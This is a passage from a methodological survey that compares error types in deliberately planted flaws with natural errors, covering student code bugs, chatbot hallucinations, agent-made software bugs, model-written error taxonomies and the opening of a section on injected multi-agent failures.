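In *Learning Programming, Syntax Errors and Institution-specific Factors*, Ahadi, Lister and colleagues (2018) repeated the student tally with about 800 students at one university in Sydney. They used the same 18 types and detection method, so their results show how much two groups of real students can differ.

The shares of error types among the Sydney students' 2,824 mistakes are 0.24 away from the worldwide shares on the 18 types and 0.06 away on the three classes. GPT-4's bugs, at 0.25 and 0.02, are about as close to the worldwide shares as these real students' mistakes are. The comparison slightly favors the Sydney students because their larger sample contains less noise.

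Some of the differences in Sydney have simple explanations. The course did not teach interfaces, so students almost never made the mistake of leaving out an interface's methods, and few exercises involved comparing strings. The students also worked under exam conditions. GPT-4 had no such reasons to differ, since its prompt included the worldwide shares as targets. Still, developers of a tutoring system for a new course would face similar uncertainty if they used the worldwide tally itself.

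Adding the frequencies to the list reduced the gap from 0.13 to 0.02 on three classes, but only from 0.32 to 0.25 on 18 types. With about 110 bugs per prompt, the drop on 18 types could easily be due to chance.

A single distance would hide most of this variation. Researchers should report the gap at several levels of the taxonomy, chosen before they see the results. They should include the noise floor for each level, a comparison between two natural sets if one exists, and the distances with and without outside errors. The level that matters most depends on the use. Three classes would be enough to test a detector that finds all syntax errors equally often, but hardly any detector will find missing brackets as often as misplaced semicolons.

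### Four kinds of off-by-one error

Altadmri and Brown's data covered a very wide range of programs, so GPT-4's bugs may have differed from the students' partly because its five programs were different. MacNeil and colleagues therefore ran a second study based on work by Rigby and colleagues, who had counted off-by-one errors in more than 22,000 submissions by 900 students. The students all worked on the same four problems in C, each involving looping over an array, a numbered list of values.

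The taxonomy has four types: reading past the end of the array, missing its first element, missing its last element, and reading before its start. These made up 64.6%, 20.9%, 7.5% and 6.9% of the students' bugs. When the prompt included these frequencies, the four types made up 30%, 21%, 19% and 21% of GPT-4's outputs. The rest were combinations of two types, other errors and one refusal. The difference between GPT-4's distribution and the students' was statistically significant for all three prompts, with a chi-square of 69.9 even when the prompt included the frequencies.

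If we count only outputs with one of the four types, the total variation distance for that prompt is 0.32, about five times the noise floor. The shares are again close to the 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% that would result if GPT-4 included one bug of each type in every set of five and made the fifth bug another of the most common type.

Merging the two ways of leaving the array into one category, and the two ways of missing an element into another, also reduces the gap here, from 0.32 to 0.16. Under a taxonomy with a single class for logic errors, all four types would share a category and the gap would be zero. The first study found a match across three broad classes, while the second found no match across four subtypes of a single error. On the 18 types, the first study's gap is 0.25, much closer to the second's 0.32.

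The bugs outside the four types raise the same problem as before. The unguided prompt asked for off-by-one errors, but 44% of the outputs fit none of the types. Some of these subtracted one from a total just before returning it, which is arguably an off-by-one error but does not involve an array index.

### Newer models

Later work has neither confirmed nor refuted the match on three classes. Keramati and colleagues, who studied Java errors planted by Claude Sonnet 4, cite the finding that models can produce realistic error patterns when given the typical frequencies. But they did not give Claude any frequencies, and they studied only logic errors in code that compiles. The natural errors in their study also came from students.

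The total variation distance across the eight categories is 0.34, with a noise floor of about 0.09. The published shares for Claude add up to only 98.8%, which is consistent with two of the 196 items being missing, so this calculation rescales them. Claude planted too many errors both in conditions and at the boundaries of a range, so merging those two categories would leave the distance at 0.34.

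The residual category has a large effect on the gap. It includes submissions with several faults and solutions whose whole approach was wrong. Leaving it out reduces the gap to 0.23. Merging the seven named types into one and keeping the residual category gives a gap of 0.21, so a taxonomy with only two categories, "named type" and "other", would still show a clear difference.

However, annotators rated Claude's errors as more authentic than the students' real ones, with averages of 4.27 and 3.78 on a five-point scale. Keramati and colleagues think that errors scored higher when they looked like a single, recognisable misconception, and they compare Claude to an "idealized novice". Its errors were more typical than those of actual students, as one would expect from a generator that leaves out the messy cases.

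Only Claude's errors have type labels, and other models may differ. The team also measured how many structural changes separated each synthetic submission from the most similar student program. The average was 16 to 25 for Claude, depending on the prompting method, and 81 to 101 for GPT-5.

In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) put planted and human bugs in the same programs. They started with 3,043 faulty programming contest entries, written by people in C++, Python or Java, and 1,361 corrected versions. GPT-5 and a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, each added one bug to every program, for a total of 8,808 planted bugs. This design could remove a major weakness of the GPT-4 study, because the human and planted bugs come from the same tasks.

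So far, the paper reports type shares only for the planted bugs, in five broad categories such as loops and conditions. Comparing them with the human bugs would require labeling the human bugs under the same rules. The labels on the planted bugs also need checking, because they come from the models that inserted the bugs, and the automatic validation tests only whether a program still has valid syntax. Some of the supposed bugs may not cause any failure.

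Five categories would also be few for such a comparison, because a match could hide differences that cancel out within a category, as they did in GPT-4's syntax errors. A difference between the frequencies would still be informative, since it would remain however finely the same labels were divided. Granger and colleagues would have preferred errors that models make by accident but considered collecting them at scale infeasible, so even a fully labelled version would compare planted bugs with people's natural errors, not models'.

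## Chatbot hallucinations: direction of the divergence and errors outside the taxonomy

When GPT-4 planted bugs in student programs without guidance, most of them fitted none of the 18 types of student bug. A study of chatbot hallucinations, statements not supported by the chatbot's source material, found the opposite imbalance. Almost a third of the natural errors fitted no named type, compared with 5% or less of the planted ones.

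Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, sorted one set of natural errors and three sets of planted errors into six categories and calculated how far each planted set diverged from the natural one. The natural errors came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which generated the chatbot's answers in conversations from OpenDialKG, a collection of human dialogues mainly about films, books, music and sport. The model was given the relevant facts with each conversation. Crowd workers judged 402 of its answers and found hallucinations in 183.

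### Three ways to plant a hallucination

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, created the first planted set, FADE, by swapping entities such as people or films in human-written replies. For the second set, HaluEval, a language model altered human replies according to predefined hallucination criteria.

Zhang and colleagues made the third set by asking GPT-4 to edit a detail in the chatbot's own answers, without naming any error types. These rewrites are not strictly planted flaws, because many of the answers were already faulty. In a check of 100 answers, 59 contained a hallucination before editing. For such answers, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a hallucination that was harder to detect. Some of the resemblance between the rewrites and the natural errors could therefore come from errors already in the answers.

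The taxonomy has five named types and a residual category. Suppose a chatbot knows only that Ridley Scott directed the 2021 film *House of Gucci*. These invented answers illustrate the named types:

- **Added attribute:** The film is three hours long.
- **Changed relation:** Ridley Scott stars in the film.
- **New entity:** The answer names a composer whom the facts do not mention.
- **Overclaiming:** The chatbot offers to book cinema tickets, which it cannot do.
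- **Faulty inference:** The film came out before another one from 2019.

The next table combines the three smaller types, whose share is whatever the other rows leave of 100%.

| Type | Natural, GPT-4 (%) | HaluEval (%) | FADE (%) | Rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 54.0 | 43.5 | 15.6 | 53.0 |
| New entity | 5.0 | 37.0 | 67.5 | 16.0 |
| Changed relation, overclaiming or faulty inference | 10.0 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 26.0 |
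| None of the above | 31.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The rewrites come closest to the natural errors, with a total variation distance of 0.27, compared with 0.40 for HaluEval and 0.65 for FADE. If the natural sample contained about 200 errors and the rewrites 144, sampling noise alone would produce a distance of about 0.06, so chance is an unlikely explanation even for the smallest gap. It is unknown how consistently annotators applied the six categories, because the paper reports agreement only on whether an answer contains a hallucination (kappa = 0.583).

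### What the residual category hides

The residual category accounts for 26 of the 27 points of difference between the rewrites and the natural errors. Leaving it out would reduce the distance only from 0.27 to 0.22, because the other categories' shares would change. Among errors with a named type, added attributes make up 78% of the natural set and 56% of the rewrites, although their shares of all errors are nearly equal, at 54% and 53%.

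The imbalance probably reflects how the taxonomy was developed. Zhang and colleagues sorted 144 of their own rewrites and also drew on earlier lists such as FRANK's. Three of the five named types describe edits: adding an attribute, changing a relation and adding an entity. These types suit planted errors, which are made by editing a text, but a chatbot can make errors that do not look like a small edit to a correct answer.

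Zhang and colleagues don't describe the errors in the residual category. *DiaHalu* (2024), a benchmark of longer conversations, has separate types for incoherent and irrelevant answers. Incoherence is unlikely to explain much of the 31%, because the crowd workers were told to ignore it, but irrelevance might. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 11 types, including contradictions within an answer and failures to follow instructions. Checking whether either list covers the unclassified errors would require reading them.

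Even equal shares of unclassified errors would be poor evidence that the planted and natural errors match. If 31% of a planted set also fitted no named type, this category would add nothing to the measured distance, although the two groups of unclassified errors might have nothing in common. The true distance could then be up to 0.31 larger. For the rewrites, differences within this category could add at most 0.05, because only 5% of the planted errors are unclassified.

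### FADE matched a different taxonomy

FADE's large gap is surprising because Das and colleagues studied natural errors. They collected answers from GPT-2, an older model, and had crowd workers sort the hallucinations into eight types. They then made a version of FADE called "Observed", in which each type appears at roughly its average natural frequency.

But all eight types concern entities. They distinguish, for example, whether the wrong entity resembles the right one and whether it came up earlier in the conversation. The taxonomy used by Zhang and colleagues lacks many of these distinctions, and 67.5% of FADE's errors count as new entities under it. FADE's taxonomy has no obvious place for an invented running time, and its published results include no residual category showing how often errors did not fit.

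A planted set can therefore have realistic frequencies in one taxonomy and unrealistic ones in another, even if both are fairly detailed. The change from GPT-2 to GPT-4 may also explain part of FADE's gap. Zhang and colleagues do not say which version of FADE they used.

FADE's target frequencies differed between decoding settings, which control how a model chooses each next word. Das and colleagues generated GPT-2's answers with four settings, and "Observed" averages the results over all four. The total variation distance is 0.30 between a setting that always picks the most likely word and one that samples from the few most likely words. With 200 answers per setting and few hallucinations in each, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.17. The excess over chance suggests that changing a setting can alter a model's natural errors, so researchers should report the settings as well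 as the model when making comparisons.

### Which distribution comes first

Zhang and colleagues measured the gaps with KL divergence, and their notation puts the planted set first. To check this order, the table shows the divergence in both directions, calculated from the four rows above. All values except the published ones are new calculations, and both KL divergences use natural logarithms.

| Measure | HaluEval | FADE | Rewrites |
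|---|---|---|---|
| KL as published | 0.671 | 1.527 | 0.340 |
| KL, planted first | 0.70 | 1.51 | 0.33 |
| KL, natural first | 0.88 | 1.14 | 0.42 |
| JSD (bits) | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The published values are close, but not identical, to those calculated with the planted set first. HaluEval's 0.70 is a little too high, since combining types should never raise a divergence. One of the printed numbers for HaluEval is probably slightly wrong, but the error is too small to cast doubt on the direction.

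With the planted set first, HaluEval's residual category contributes 0.016 × ln(0.016/0.310), or −0.05, so it slightly lowers the total even though it has the most serious shortage of planted errors. With the natural set first, it contributes 0.310 × ln(0.310/0.016), or 0.92.

New entities have the opposite effect because HaluEval contains too many of them. They contribute 0.74 to the divergence with the planted set first and −0.10 with the natural set first. FADE has an even larger surplus of new entities, so its divergence, unlike the other two, is higher with the planted set first.

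Suppose a generator reproduced the natural errors perfectly, except that it never planted any from the residual category. Its divergence would be −ln(1 − 0.31), or 0.37, with the planted set first, and infinite with the natural set first. The 0.37 is only slightly worse than the rewrites' 0.340, even though the generator would miss 31% of natural errors.

Which direction of the divergence is better depends on what the planted flaws are for. If they form a test that stands in for natural errors, the main danger is that the test omits something the chatbot often gets wrong, and putting the natural set first makes such gaps easy to see. Putting the planted set first is more useful for finding error types that a generator produces too often, such as FADE's new entities. The three sets rank the same in both directions here, but FADE's divergence is 4.5 times that of the rewrites in one direction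 and 2.7 times in the other.

### Empty categories and smoothing

KL divergence is infinite when a type occurs in the first distribution but not in the second. With the planted set first, this happens if the natural sample lacks any planted type. Faulty inferences make up only 0.4% of the natural errors, compared with 1.8% of FADE's. If the natural sample had contained none, FADE's published divergence would have been infinite instead of 1.527.

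A common remedy is smoothing, which adds a small count to every category before calculating the shares. But the choice of count can determine the result. Suppose the residual category held 31% of natural errors but none of 144 planted errors. With the natural set first, that category would contribute 1.19 to the KL divergence if researchers added 1 to each of the six counts, 1.40 if they added 0.5, and 3.32 if they added 0.001. Anyone who reports a smoothed KL divergence should therefore state the added count.

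The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite without smoothing because it compares each set with the average of the two. A type missing from one set still has half of its share from the other set in that average, so the ratio inside the logarithm is never more than 2. In bits, such a type contributes exactly half of its share in the set that contains it, so the residual category in this example would contribute 0.155 bits.

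### The same order in the detector scores

Zhang and colleagues trained T5-base, a small language model, separately on each planted set and tested each resulting detector on 312 of the chatbot's answers. The detector trained on the rewrites had the highest F1 score (averaged over faulty and correct answers) at 0.762, followed by those trained on HaluEval at 0.702 and FADE at 0.625. Detectors scored higher when their training set had a smaller divergence.

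Three sets are too few to establish a relation, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. The scores are also imprecise. With 312 answers, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and the uncertainty in F1 is probably similar.

The sets also differ in their correct examples. The HaluEval and FADE detectors learned from human replies as correct examples but were tested on GPT-4's writing. For the rewrites, GPT-4 also edited the chatbot's answers to make them faithful to the facts. When Zhang and colleagues used the unedited answers as correct examples, F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.683, below HaluEval's score. The planted errors were the same in both cases, so their divergence from the natural errors was too.

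This result suggests that the correct examples matter at least as much as the difference in error types between HaluEval and the rewrites. One possible reason is that a detector can learn to recognize rewriting instead of hallucinations if only the faulty answers have been rewritten. Mislabelled examples may also contribute, since more than half of the unedited answers in the check contained hallucinations. The faithful versions were only somewhat better, with hallucinations in 49% of them.

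Training on the worst planted set may have been less useful than not training on planted errors. SCALE, an existing detector that needed no training for this task, scored 0.687, compared with 0.625 for FADE. On a second collection of chatbot answers, rewriting had a small advantage, with an F1 of 0.473 compared with 0.459 for the best earlier method. Zhang and colleagues did not compare error types on that collection.

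### Error rates as well as error types

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, October 2026) divides hallucination benchmarks into natural, semi-natural and synthetic ones. In a semi-natural benchmark, a model makes its own mistakes, but researchers choose conditions that make mistakes more likely. One example is PsiloQA, in which a model had to answer questions without the context it needed. Such errors are genuine, but they are skewed towards the types that the chosen conditions provoke.

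Belikova and Rykov's experiment concerns the scoring of highlighted passages, so it does not measure how well detectors transfer between these kinds of benchmark. But their warning about synthetic data is consistent with the results of Xu and colleagues, who trained a detector on planted hallucinations of 11 types. The detector reached 89.1% accuracy on new planted hallucinations. On FaithBench, the deliberately difficult set of natural errors in summaries, its balanced accuracy was 51.9%, hardly better than guessing.

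The other study, *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), tests detectors across datasets and finds that trained detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rates of their training data. These are rates of hallucinated text, not shares of error types. One detector was trained on RAGTruth, a human-annotated collection of natural errors by language models, in which hallucinations are fairly rare. Another was trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination.

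| Test set | Hallucinated words (%) | F1, trained on RAGTruth | F1, trained on PsiloQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 3.0 | 0.835 | 0.053 |
| RAGTruth question answering | 4.1 | 0.865 | 0.072 |
| FaithBench summaries | 15.4 | 0.323 | 0.225 |
| Mu-SHROOM question answering | 32.6 | 0.435 | 0.556 |
| Older models' XSum summaries | 46.6 | 0.357 | 0.547 |

The detector trained on PsiloQA flags too many words where hallucinations are rare. A detector that flagged every word would score at most about 0.06 on the RAGTruth summaries and 0.64 on the XSum summaries, so this detector's scores of 0.053 and 0.547 could reflect little more than frequent flagging. The detector trained on RAGTruth flags too few words on FaithBench and XSum. It was trained on natural errors, as were the XSum-trained detectors that did poorly on CNN/DailyMail.

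The datasets also differ in their tasks, models and rules for marking errors, so error rates are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Still, a dataset of planted errors could teach a detector to flag errors too often, even with exactly the right mix of error types, because nearly every example contains an error.

Differences in error rates may also partly explain the order of the detector scores for HaluEval, FADE and the rewrites. Each chatbot answer produced one supposedly faithful version and one hallucinated version, so half of the training examples were labelled "hallucinated". Judging by the check of 100 answers, about 72% of them actually contained a hallucination, compared with 59% of the unedited answers. Zhang and colleagues do not report the corresponding rates for the HaluEval and FADE training sets.

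## Software bugs made on purpose and by accident, sorted by a model-written taxonomy

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write a taxonomy from a pool of planted and natural software bugs. This method is more neutral than the one behind the taxonomy of chatbot errors, whose creators had mainly studied their own planted errors and whose categories suited those errors best. Tao and colleagues later used BugPilot's ten categories for SWE-Lego. BugPilot's main claim about bug types is that bugs an AI agent causes by accident, unlike bugs inserted on purpose, resemble those of human programmers. It supports this claim with a chart of the type distributions but does not measure the distance between them.

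### One agent, two instructions

Both of BugPilot's generators use Claude Sonnet 4 as a coding agent that can edit files and run commands in a copy of a real Python project. For BugInstruct, the team told the agent to insert a subtle bug that makes an existing test fail and that programmers can find only with debugging tools. For FeatAdd, the team told the agent to think of a new feature and implement it, with related changes in at least two files, without breaking existing functionality. These instructions did not mention bugs. If an existing test failed anyway, the team kept the result as a bug.

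A FeatAdd bug is therefore a natural flaw made by a model, since the agent was trying to do the task correctly. (According to one caption, the team asked the model to go on changing the code until a test failed, which would make some of these bugs less accidental. Elsewhere they describe only a check after the agent has finished.)

The human bugs come from two sources. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real GitHub issues that engineers have checked. R2E-Gym undoes changes that programmers made to their projects, which brings back the bugs those changes had fixed.

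Sonwane and colleagues took their planted bugs mainly from the collection in *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). It is roughly right to call these bugs deliberate. A model told to introduce errors made 36% of the 50,137 bugs, a program that edits code at random made 31%, and another 20% combine several bugs. But 8% come from a model rewriting a function without being asked for a bug, a method SWE-Lego also used, and 5% come from undoing programmers' earlier changes. Sonwane and colleagues do not report how their own sample of 1,000 divides among these methods.

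The next table compares the five sets. The patch is the code change that separates the working version from the faulty one.

| Set | Origin of the bugs | Files changed | Patch length (tokens) | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | People | 1.2 | 394 | 70.8 |
| R2E-Gym | People | 2.6 | 353 | 63.5 |
| SWE-smith | Mostly planted | 1.2 | 598 | 65.9 |
| BugInstruct | Agent, on purpose | 1.3 | 435 | 54.6 |
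| FeatAdd | Agent, by accident | 4.2 | 4,376 | 41.4 |

On all three measures, the accidental bugs are the least like the human ones. Part of the difference in size is superficial, because a FeatAdd patch contains the whole feature as well as the fault. About half of its lines are documentation, and about half of its files are new. The fault may be small, but finding it still requires searching much more code.

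The sets also differ in how the bugs were detected. A human bug in SWE-bench Verified got past the project's existing tests, and the tests that expose it were added with the fix. A FeatAdd bug has to fail an existing test, so a programmer who ran the tests before saving the change would have caught it. Mistakes that crash a program immediately, such as a missing import, are therefore likely to be more common among FeatAdd bugs than among user-reported bugs, even if agents and people make the same mistakes when writing code.

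### One letter for every bug

To make the taxonomy, the team pooled the bugs from all the datasets. A language model summarized each bug and suggested possible types. It then summarized groups of these summaries, and repeated the process until ten categories remained. Each category has a letter, a short definition, typical symptoms and common fixes. In a second prompt, the team gave a model this taxonomy with one bug's description and patch, and asked for its reasoning and the letter of one category.

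Pooling improves on a taxonomy built from one side, because a type that occurs only in human code can still get a category. But the pool was not balanced. If it consisted of the 4,285 bugs in the table's samples, 65% of them came from SWE-smith or the two agent methods.

The guide has no "other" category, so the model had to assign every bug to one of the listed categories. The categories also overlap. If someone renames a method that other code still calls, the bug fits both interface mismatch, which covers renamed methods, and missing attribute. "Shared mutable defaults" are listed under copying errors, but they also fit faulty bookkeeping, which includes shared state of any kind. Because each bug gets only one letter, the share of bugs in each overlapping category depends on which category the model tends to choose.

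Sonwane and colleagues print nine accidental bugs as illustrations, one for each category except security leaks. At least three fit poorly:

- **Copying and mutability:** A test in Pygments, a tool for coloring source code, fails because the contrast between some colors has improved. Nothing in the report concerns copying.
- **Files and resources:** A function for web addresses goes wrong when it receives an empty value. The category for input validation covers exactly this.
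- **Protocols and specifications:** Some code examples in a library's documentation fail their checks. According to the bug report, the library itself seems to work.

In the example for interface mismatches, an agent added a "technology" module to Faker, a library that generates fake data, and a test failed because it compares the available modules with a fixed list. A programmer who wanted the new module would update the list. If many FeatAdd bugs are like this one, part of the set is features that the old tests did not expect, rather than bugs.

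Nine examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and the paper gives no agreement figure for the labels. Labelling was also harder for some sets than for others. For FeatAdd, the model had to find the fault in a patch about eleven times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified. A model wrote FeatAdd's bug reports from the output of failed tests, while people wrote the issues in SWE-bench Verified. If a report describes little more than the symptom, the labelling model may well choose a category based on that symptom.

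### What the prompt had already suggested

In the chart, SWE-smith's bugs are heavily skewed towards logic bugs, which the team attributes to SWE-smith's rules and small local edits. SWE-Lego's synthetic bugs, made with two of the same methods, are also skewed towards logic bugs. Most BugInstruct bugs fall into two other categories, errors in tracking a program's state and errors of copying or mutability. FeatAdd's bugs are spread more evenly over the ten categories than any other set's, and Sonwane and colleagues describe them as similar to both human sets.

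BugInstruct's skew has a simple explanation in its prompt. The team listed five kinds of bug that the agent might introduce:

- changes deep inside nested data
- global variables that one function alters and another relies on
- recursive functions that share a default value
- several operations that use the same object without copying it
- methods that unexpectedly modify an object they should only inspect

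All five belong to the two categories that later dominated the results. The agent did roughly what the instructions suggested, and GPT-4 may have done the same when it worked through a list of student errors.

The comparison therefore cannot show that deliberate bugs are inherently unnatural. The two deliberate sets differ greatly, with one leaning towards logic bugs and the other towards shared-state bugs, so the method and the wording of the prompt clearly affect which types appear. In a fairer test of intention, researchers would ask the agent for a bug without suggesting types, or suggest types in the proportions found in human code.

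### The most even set is not the closest

Human bugs are not evenly spread across categories, although Sonwane and colleagues treat FeatAdd's even spread as evidence that it matches real bugs. In SWE-Lego, which uses the same ten categories, logic bugs and interface mismatches make up 56.5% of the real bugs. A set with 10% in every category would be farther from these real bugs (total variation distance 0.43) than SWE-Lego's synthetic bugs are (0.355), even though the synthetic bugs have an excess of logic errors.

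This shows that a set can become more diverse and less realistic at the same time, but it does not measure FeatAdd's own distance, because FeatAdd is not perfectly even and SWE-Lego's labels come from another project. The shares behind BugPilot's chart would give that distance, and the samples seem large enough. With 785 accidental bugs and 500 from SWE-bench Verified, and shares like those of SWE-Lego's real bugs, the noise floor would be about 0.06. The distance between SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym would also be worth reporting, to show how much two sets of human bugs differ under the same labels.

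Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reasoned the same way in *SWE-at-Scale*. They trained a model to insert bugs by showing it 13,407 real fixes in reverse, and labelled bug types with BugPilot's method. They present the generator's "more balanced range" of types as a sign that it has captured a richer distribution of bugs. But they had selected the training examples to balance the types as far as they could, so some of the balance comes from that selection. Even so, logic and interface bugs remained the most common types, which they attribute to the frequency of these bugs in real fixes.

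The main measure of diversity is entropy, which is highest when all bug types are equally frequent. It increased from 0.58 to 2.06 bits as the number of attempts per file rose from 5 to 200, which shows that the model does not keep producing the same type of bug. But entropy would also be high for a generator that planted security leaks as often as logic errors.

### Better training data, for several possible reasons

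If accidental bugs are more realistic, they might also be better for training. Sonwane and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 5,621 successful attempts to fix bugs from SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. They then trained copies of this model, each on about 1,200 more attempts from a single source, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, averaging the results of three runs.

| Further training | Issues solved (%) |
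|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| BugInstruct | 49.9 |
| SWE-smith | 50.5 |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7 |
| FeatAdd | 51.9 |

Training on the accidental bugs gave a score about two points higher than training on the deliberate ones, a difference of ten issues out of 500. A single score on 500 issues has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The error of the difference should be smaller, because all the models were tested on the same issues, but the paper does not report it. The same kind of training on FeatAdd did not improve a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which scored 41.1% without the extra bugs and either 40.4% or 41.1% with them, depending on the table. Reinforcement learning on FeatAdd, in which the model practises on the bugs itself, raised the smaller model's score to 42.2%.

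Even if the two-point difference is real, the mix of bug types may not be the reason. FeatAdd's bugs were harder and were part of much larger changes. They were also new to the model, which had already trained on SWE-smith and R2E-Gym. These differences may explain why FeatAdd did better than R2E-Gym, whose bugs come from people. If resemblance to human bugs were what mattered, R2E-Gym should have had the advantage.

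Yang and colleagues had earlier compared four of SWE-smith's own methods by training a smaller model on 507 successful attempts from each. Bugs that a model inserted on request were the least useful, with 5.7% of issues solved. Rewritten functions, where nobody had asked for a bug, gave 8.8%, undone human changes 9.2%, and random edits by a program 8.6%. All four scores have margins of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the top three are practically tied. Accidental bugs therefore had no clear advantage over random edits, such as deletions, which are entirely artificial.

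One way to isolate the effect of the mix of types would be to train separately on two equally large samples of FeatAdd bugs, one ordinary and one chosen to match BugInstruct's type shares. The bugs in both samples would then be made by the same method. The matched sample might be small, though, because BugPilot has only 1,243 successful attempts on FeatAdd bugs.

### Would another model write the same taxonomy?

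BugPilot reports only one run of the procedure that produced its categories. Two other projects repeated their procedures, but both studied language models' natural errors rather than planted ones.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied ten models' reasoning about a given text. One of the ten, Qwen3.5-27B, also criticized the individual reasoning steps in its own words and found fault with more than 30,000 of them. A clustering program sorted the criticisms into 138 groups, leaving 14% ungrouped, and the researchers merged the groups into eight categories, four for faulty use of evidence and four for faulty deductions.

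At first, nearly all the deductive errors fell into one group because the criticisms were so general (the conclusion "does not follow"). The errors divided into 53 smaller groups only after the team asked for more detail about the logic of each step. How finely a model-written taxonomy distinguishes errors can thus depend on what the prompt asks the model to describe.

To test the result, the team had a second model, Gemma-4-31B, criticize the same steps, and assigned its criticisms to the existing categories. For evidence errors, no share changed by more than three percentage points. The deductive errors were less stable:

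| Category | Qwen's criticisms (%) | Gemma's criticisms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a stated rule | 27.4 | 26.2 |
| Reverses the reasoning | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| Claims too much | 23.8 | 28.4 |
| Misreads the argument | 21.7 | 25.7 |

When each column is rescaled to 100%, the total variation distance is 0.12. If Gemma criticized about as many steps as Qwen, sampling noise would account for only about 0.01 of this. Reversed reasoning drops from second place to last and excessive claims rise from third to first, although Pham and colleagues write that the ranking stays the same. The two models may have objected to different steps, as well as describing the same errors differently. Either way, anyone who labelled planted errors with one model and natural errors with the other could find a gap of this size even if both sets had the same mix of error types.

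The team also repeated the whole discovery process with Gemma and arrived at the same eight categories. This is encouraging, but people did the final merging, and some of their decisions are debatable. For instance, the largest group under misread arguments is called "False Negative Context Claim", which sounds like it belongs in the evidence category for claims that information is missing when it is in the text. Someone else could have merged the groups differently, which would have changed the categories' shares or definitions.

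*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The model gpt-oss-120b named the first major error in each failed answer, then grouped the names into categories and revised the categories batch by batch, ending with 17.

When the team reworded the prompt and increased the sample from 10% to 15% of failures, 15 of the 17 categories reappeared, along with two new ones. The second rerun used a smaller model and only 5% of failures. Every category it produced matched one of the originals, but these covered only about half of the 17. The missing categories, which included factual errors, irrelevant content and counting errors, had accounted for 26.5% of the original labels. Because the model and the sample both changed, it is unclear which caused the gaps.

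The matching was also generous. The team did it by hand and counted "Incorrect Data Handling", for example, as equivalent to a unit conversion error. Neither rerun includes the share of each error type, so the effect on the distribution of types is unknown.

The labels under the categories are even less stable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had the same model name the errors again with reworded prompts, and in 25 of the 100 pairs of names they checked, the two names referred to different errors. Their main accuracy figure, 92%, comes from an easier test in which another model chose between the assigned category and a random one.

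Both projects suggest that the common categories tend to remain when the model changes, but their shares can shift noticeably. These shifts matter less in a comparison of planted and natural flaws if one model labels both sets with the same list, because some shifts will affect both sets alike. BugPilot used one list and one prompt, but the model may have made different mistakes on FeatAdd's long patches than on SWE-bench Verified's short ones.

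### Bugs that look real one at a time

A more direct way to test realism is to show people a bug and ask where it came from. Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) did this in *SWE-Synth* with bugs written by a model. They removed the body of a function, or of all the methods in a class, and had the model rewrite the code without seeing the original. They counted the new version as a bug if it failed a test. In one example, the model left out the code that handles invalid data. In another, it chose a function with almost the same name as the right one but slightly different output.

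Eleven people with Python experience saw these synthetic bugs mixed with real ones from GitHub. Each bug came with the faulty code, the fix, the error log and a short description by Claude. The participants identified the origin correctly in 208 of 377 cases, or 55.2%. They tended to answer "real", doing so for 65% of the real bugs and 55% of the synthetic ones. This ten-point difference is about twice its standard error if all the answers are independent, so people could tell the two apart only slightly, if at all.

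Chen and colleagues used a variant in which three engineers saw a synthetic bug beside a real one and chose the one they thought they were more likely to encounter at work. The engineers chose the synthetic bug in 61.2% of cases for the best version of SWE-at-Scale and in at most 51.8% for rewritten functions. Perfect imitations would be chosen 50% of the time, so a rate well above that means that the synthetic bugs differ from real ones in a way that engineers find more plausible, much as Claude's imitations of student errors seemed more authentic than the students' own.

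As in the Java study of student errors, judging items one at a time doesn't show how common each type is. A missing check for invalid data looks plausible whether such bugs make up 5% of the set or 50%.

Suppose a "synthetic" set consisted entirely of logic bugs taken from SWE-Lego's real tasks. No one could find anything artificial in any of them, yet the set's total variation distance from the real bugs would be 0.70, twice that of SWE-Lego's actual synthetic bugs. Someone who knew the type shares of both sets could call every logic bug synthetic and every other bug real, and would be right 85% of the time on an equal mixture. The people in the SWE-Synth survey didn't know those shares, and each judged only about 34 bugs, too few to notice that one type was slightly too common.

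## Failures of multi-agent systems: injected modes against observed ones

BugPilot's bugs came from a single agent. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task, often in roles such as planner, programmer and checker, which makes new kinds of failure possible. One agent may ignore another's correction or withhold information the others need. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted such failures in 14 categories, called modes, from MAST, a taxonomy that another team had built from natural failures. Because the modes are shared, the two type distributions can be compared directly. All the natural failures in this section come from language models.

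### Fourteen modes from observed failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built MAST from observed problems rather than a ready-made list of categories. Experts read 150 traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did) and grouped the problems they found into modes. Annotators then labelled traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, although people who had not helped shape the definitions might agree less.

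The team then used a language model to apply the taxonomy to 1,642 traces from seven systems. The model's agreement with people was somewhat lower (kappa 0.77). One trace can contain several failure modes, and some modes also appear in runs that succeed.

### How Aegis injects them

Kong and colleagues made their planted failures in three steps:

1. They collected runs in which a system solved its task. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, with settings that make its output as repeatable as possible, so that any later failure should result from the injection.
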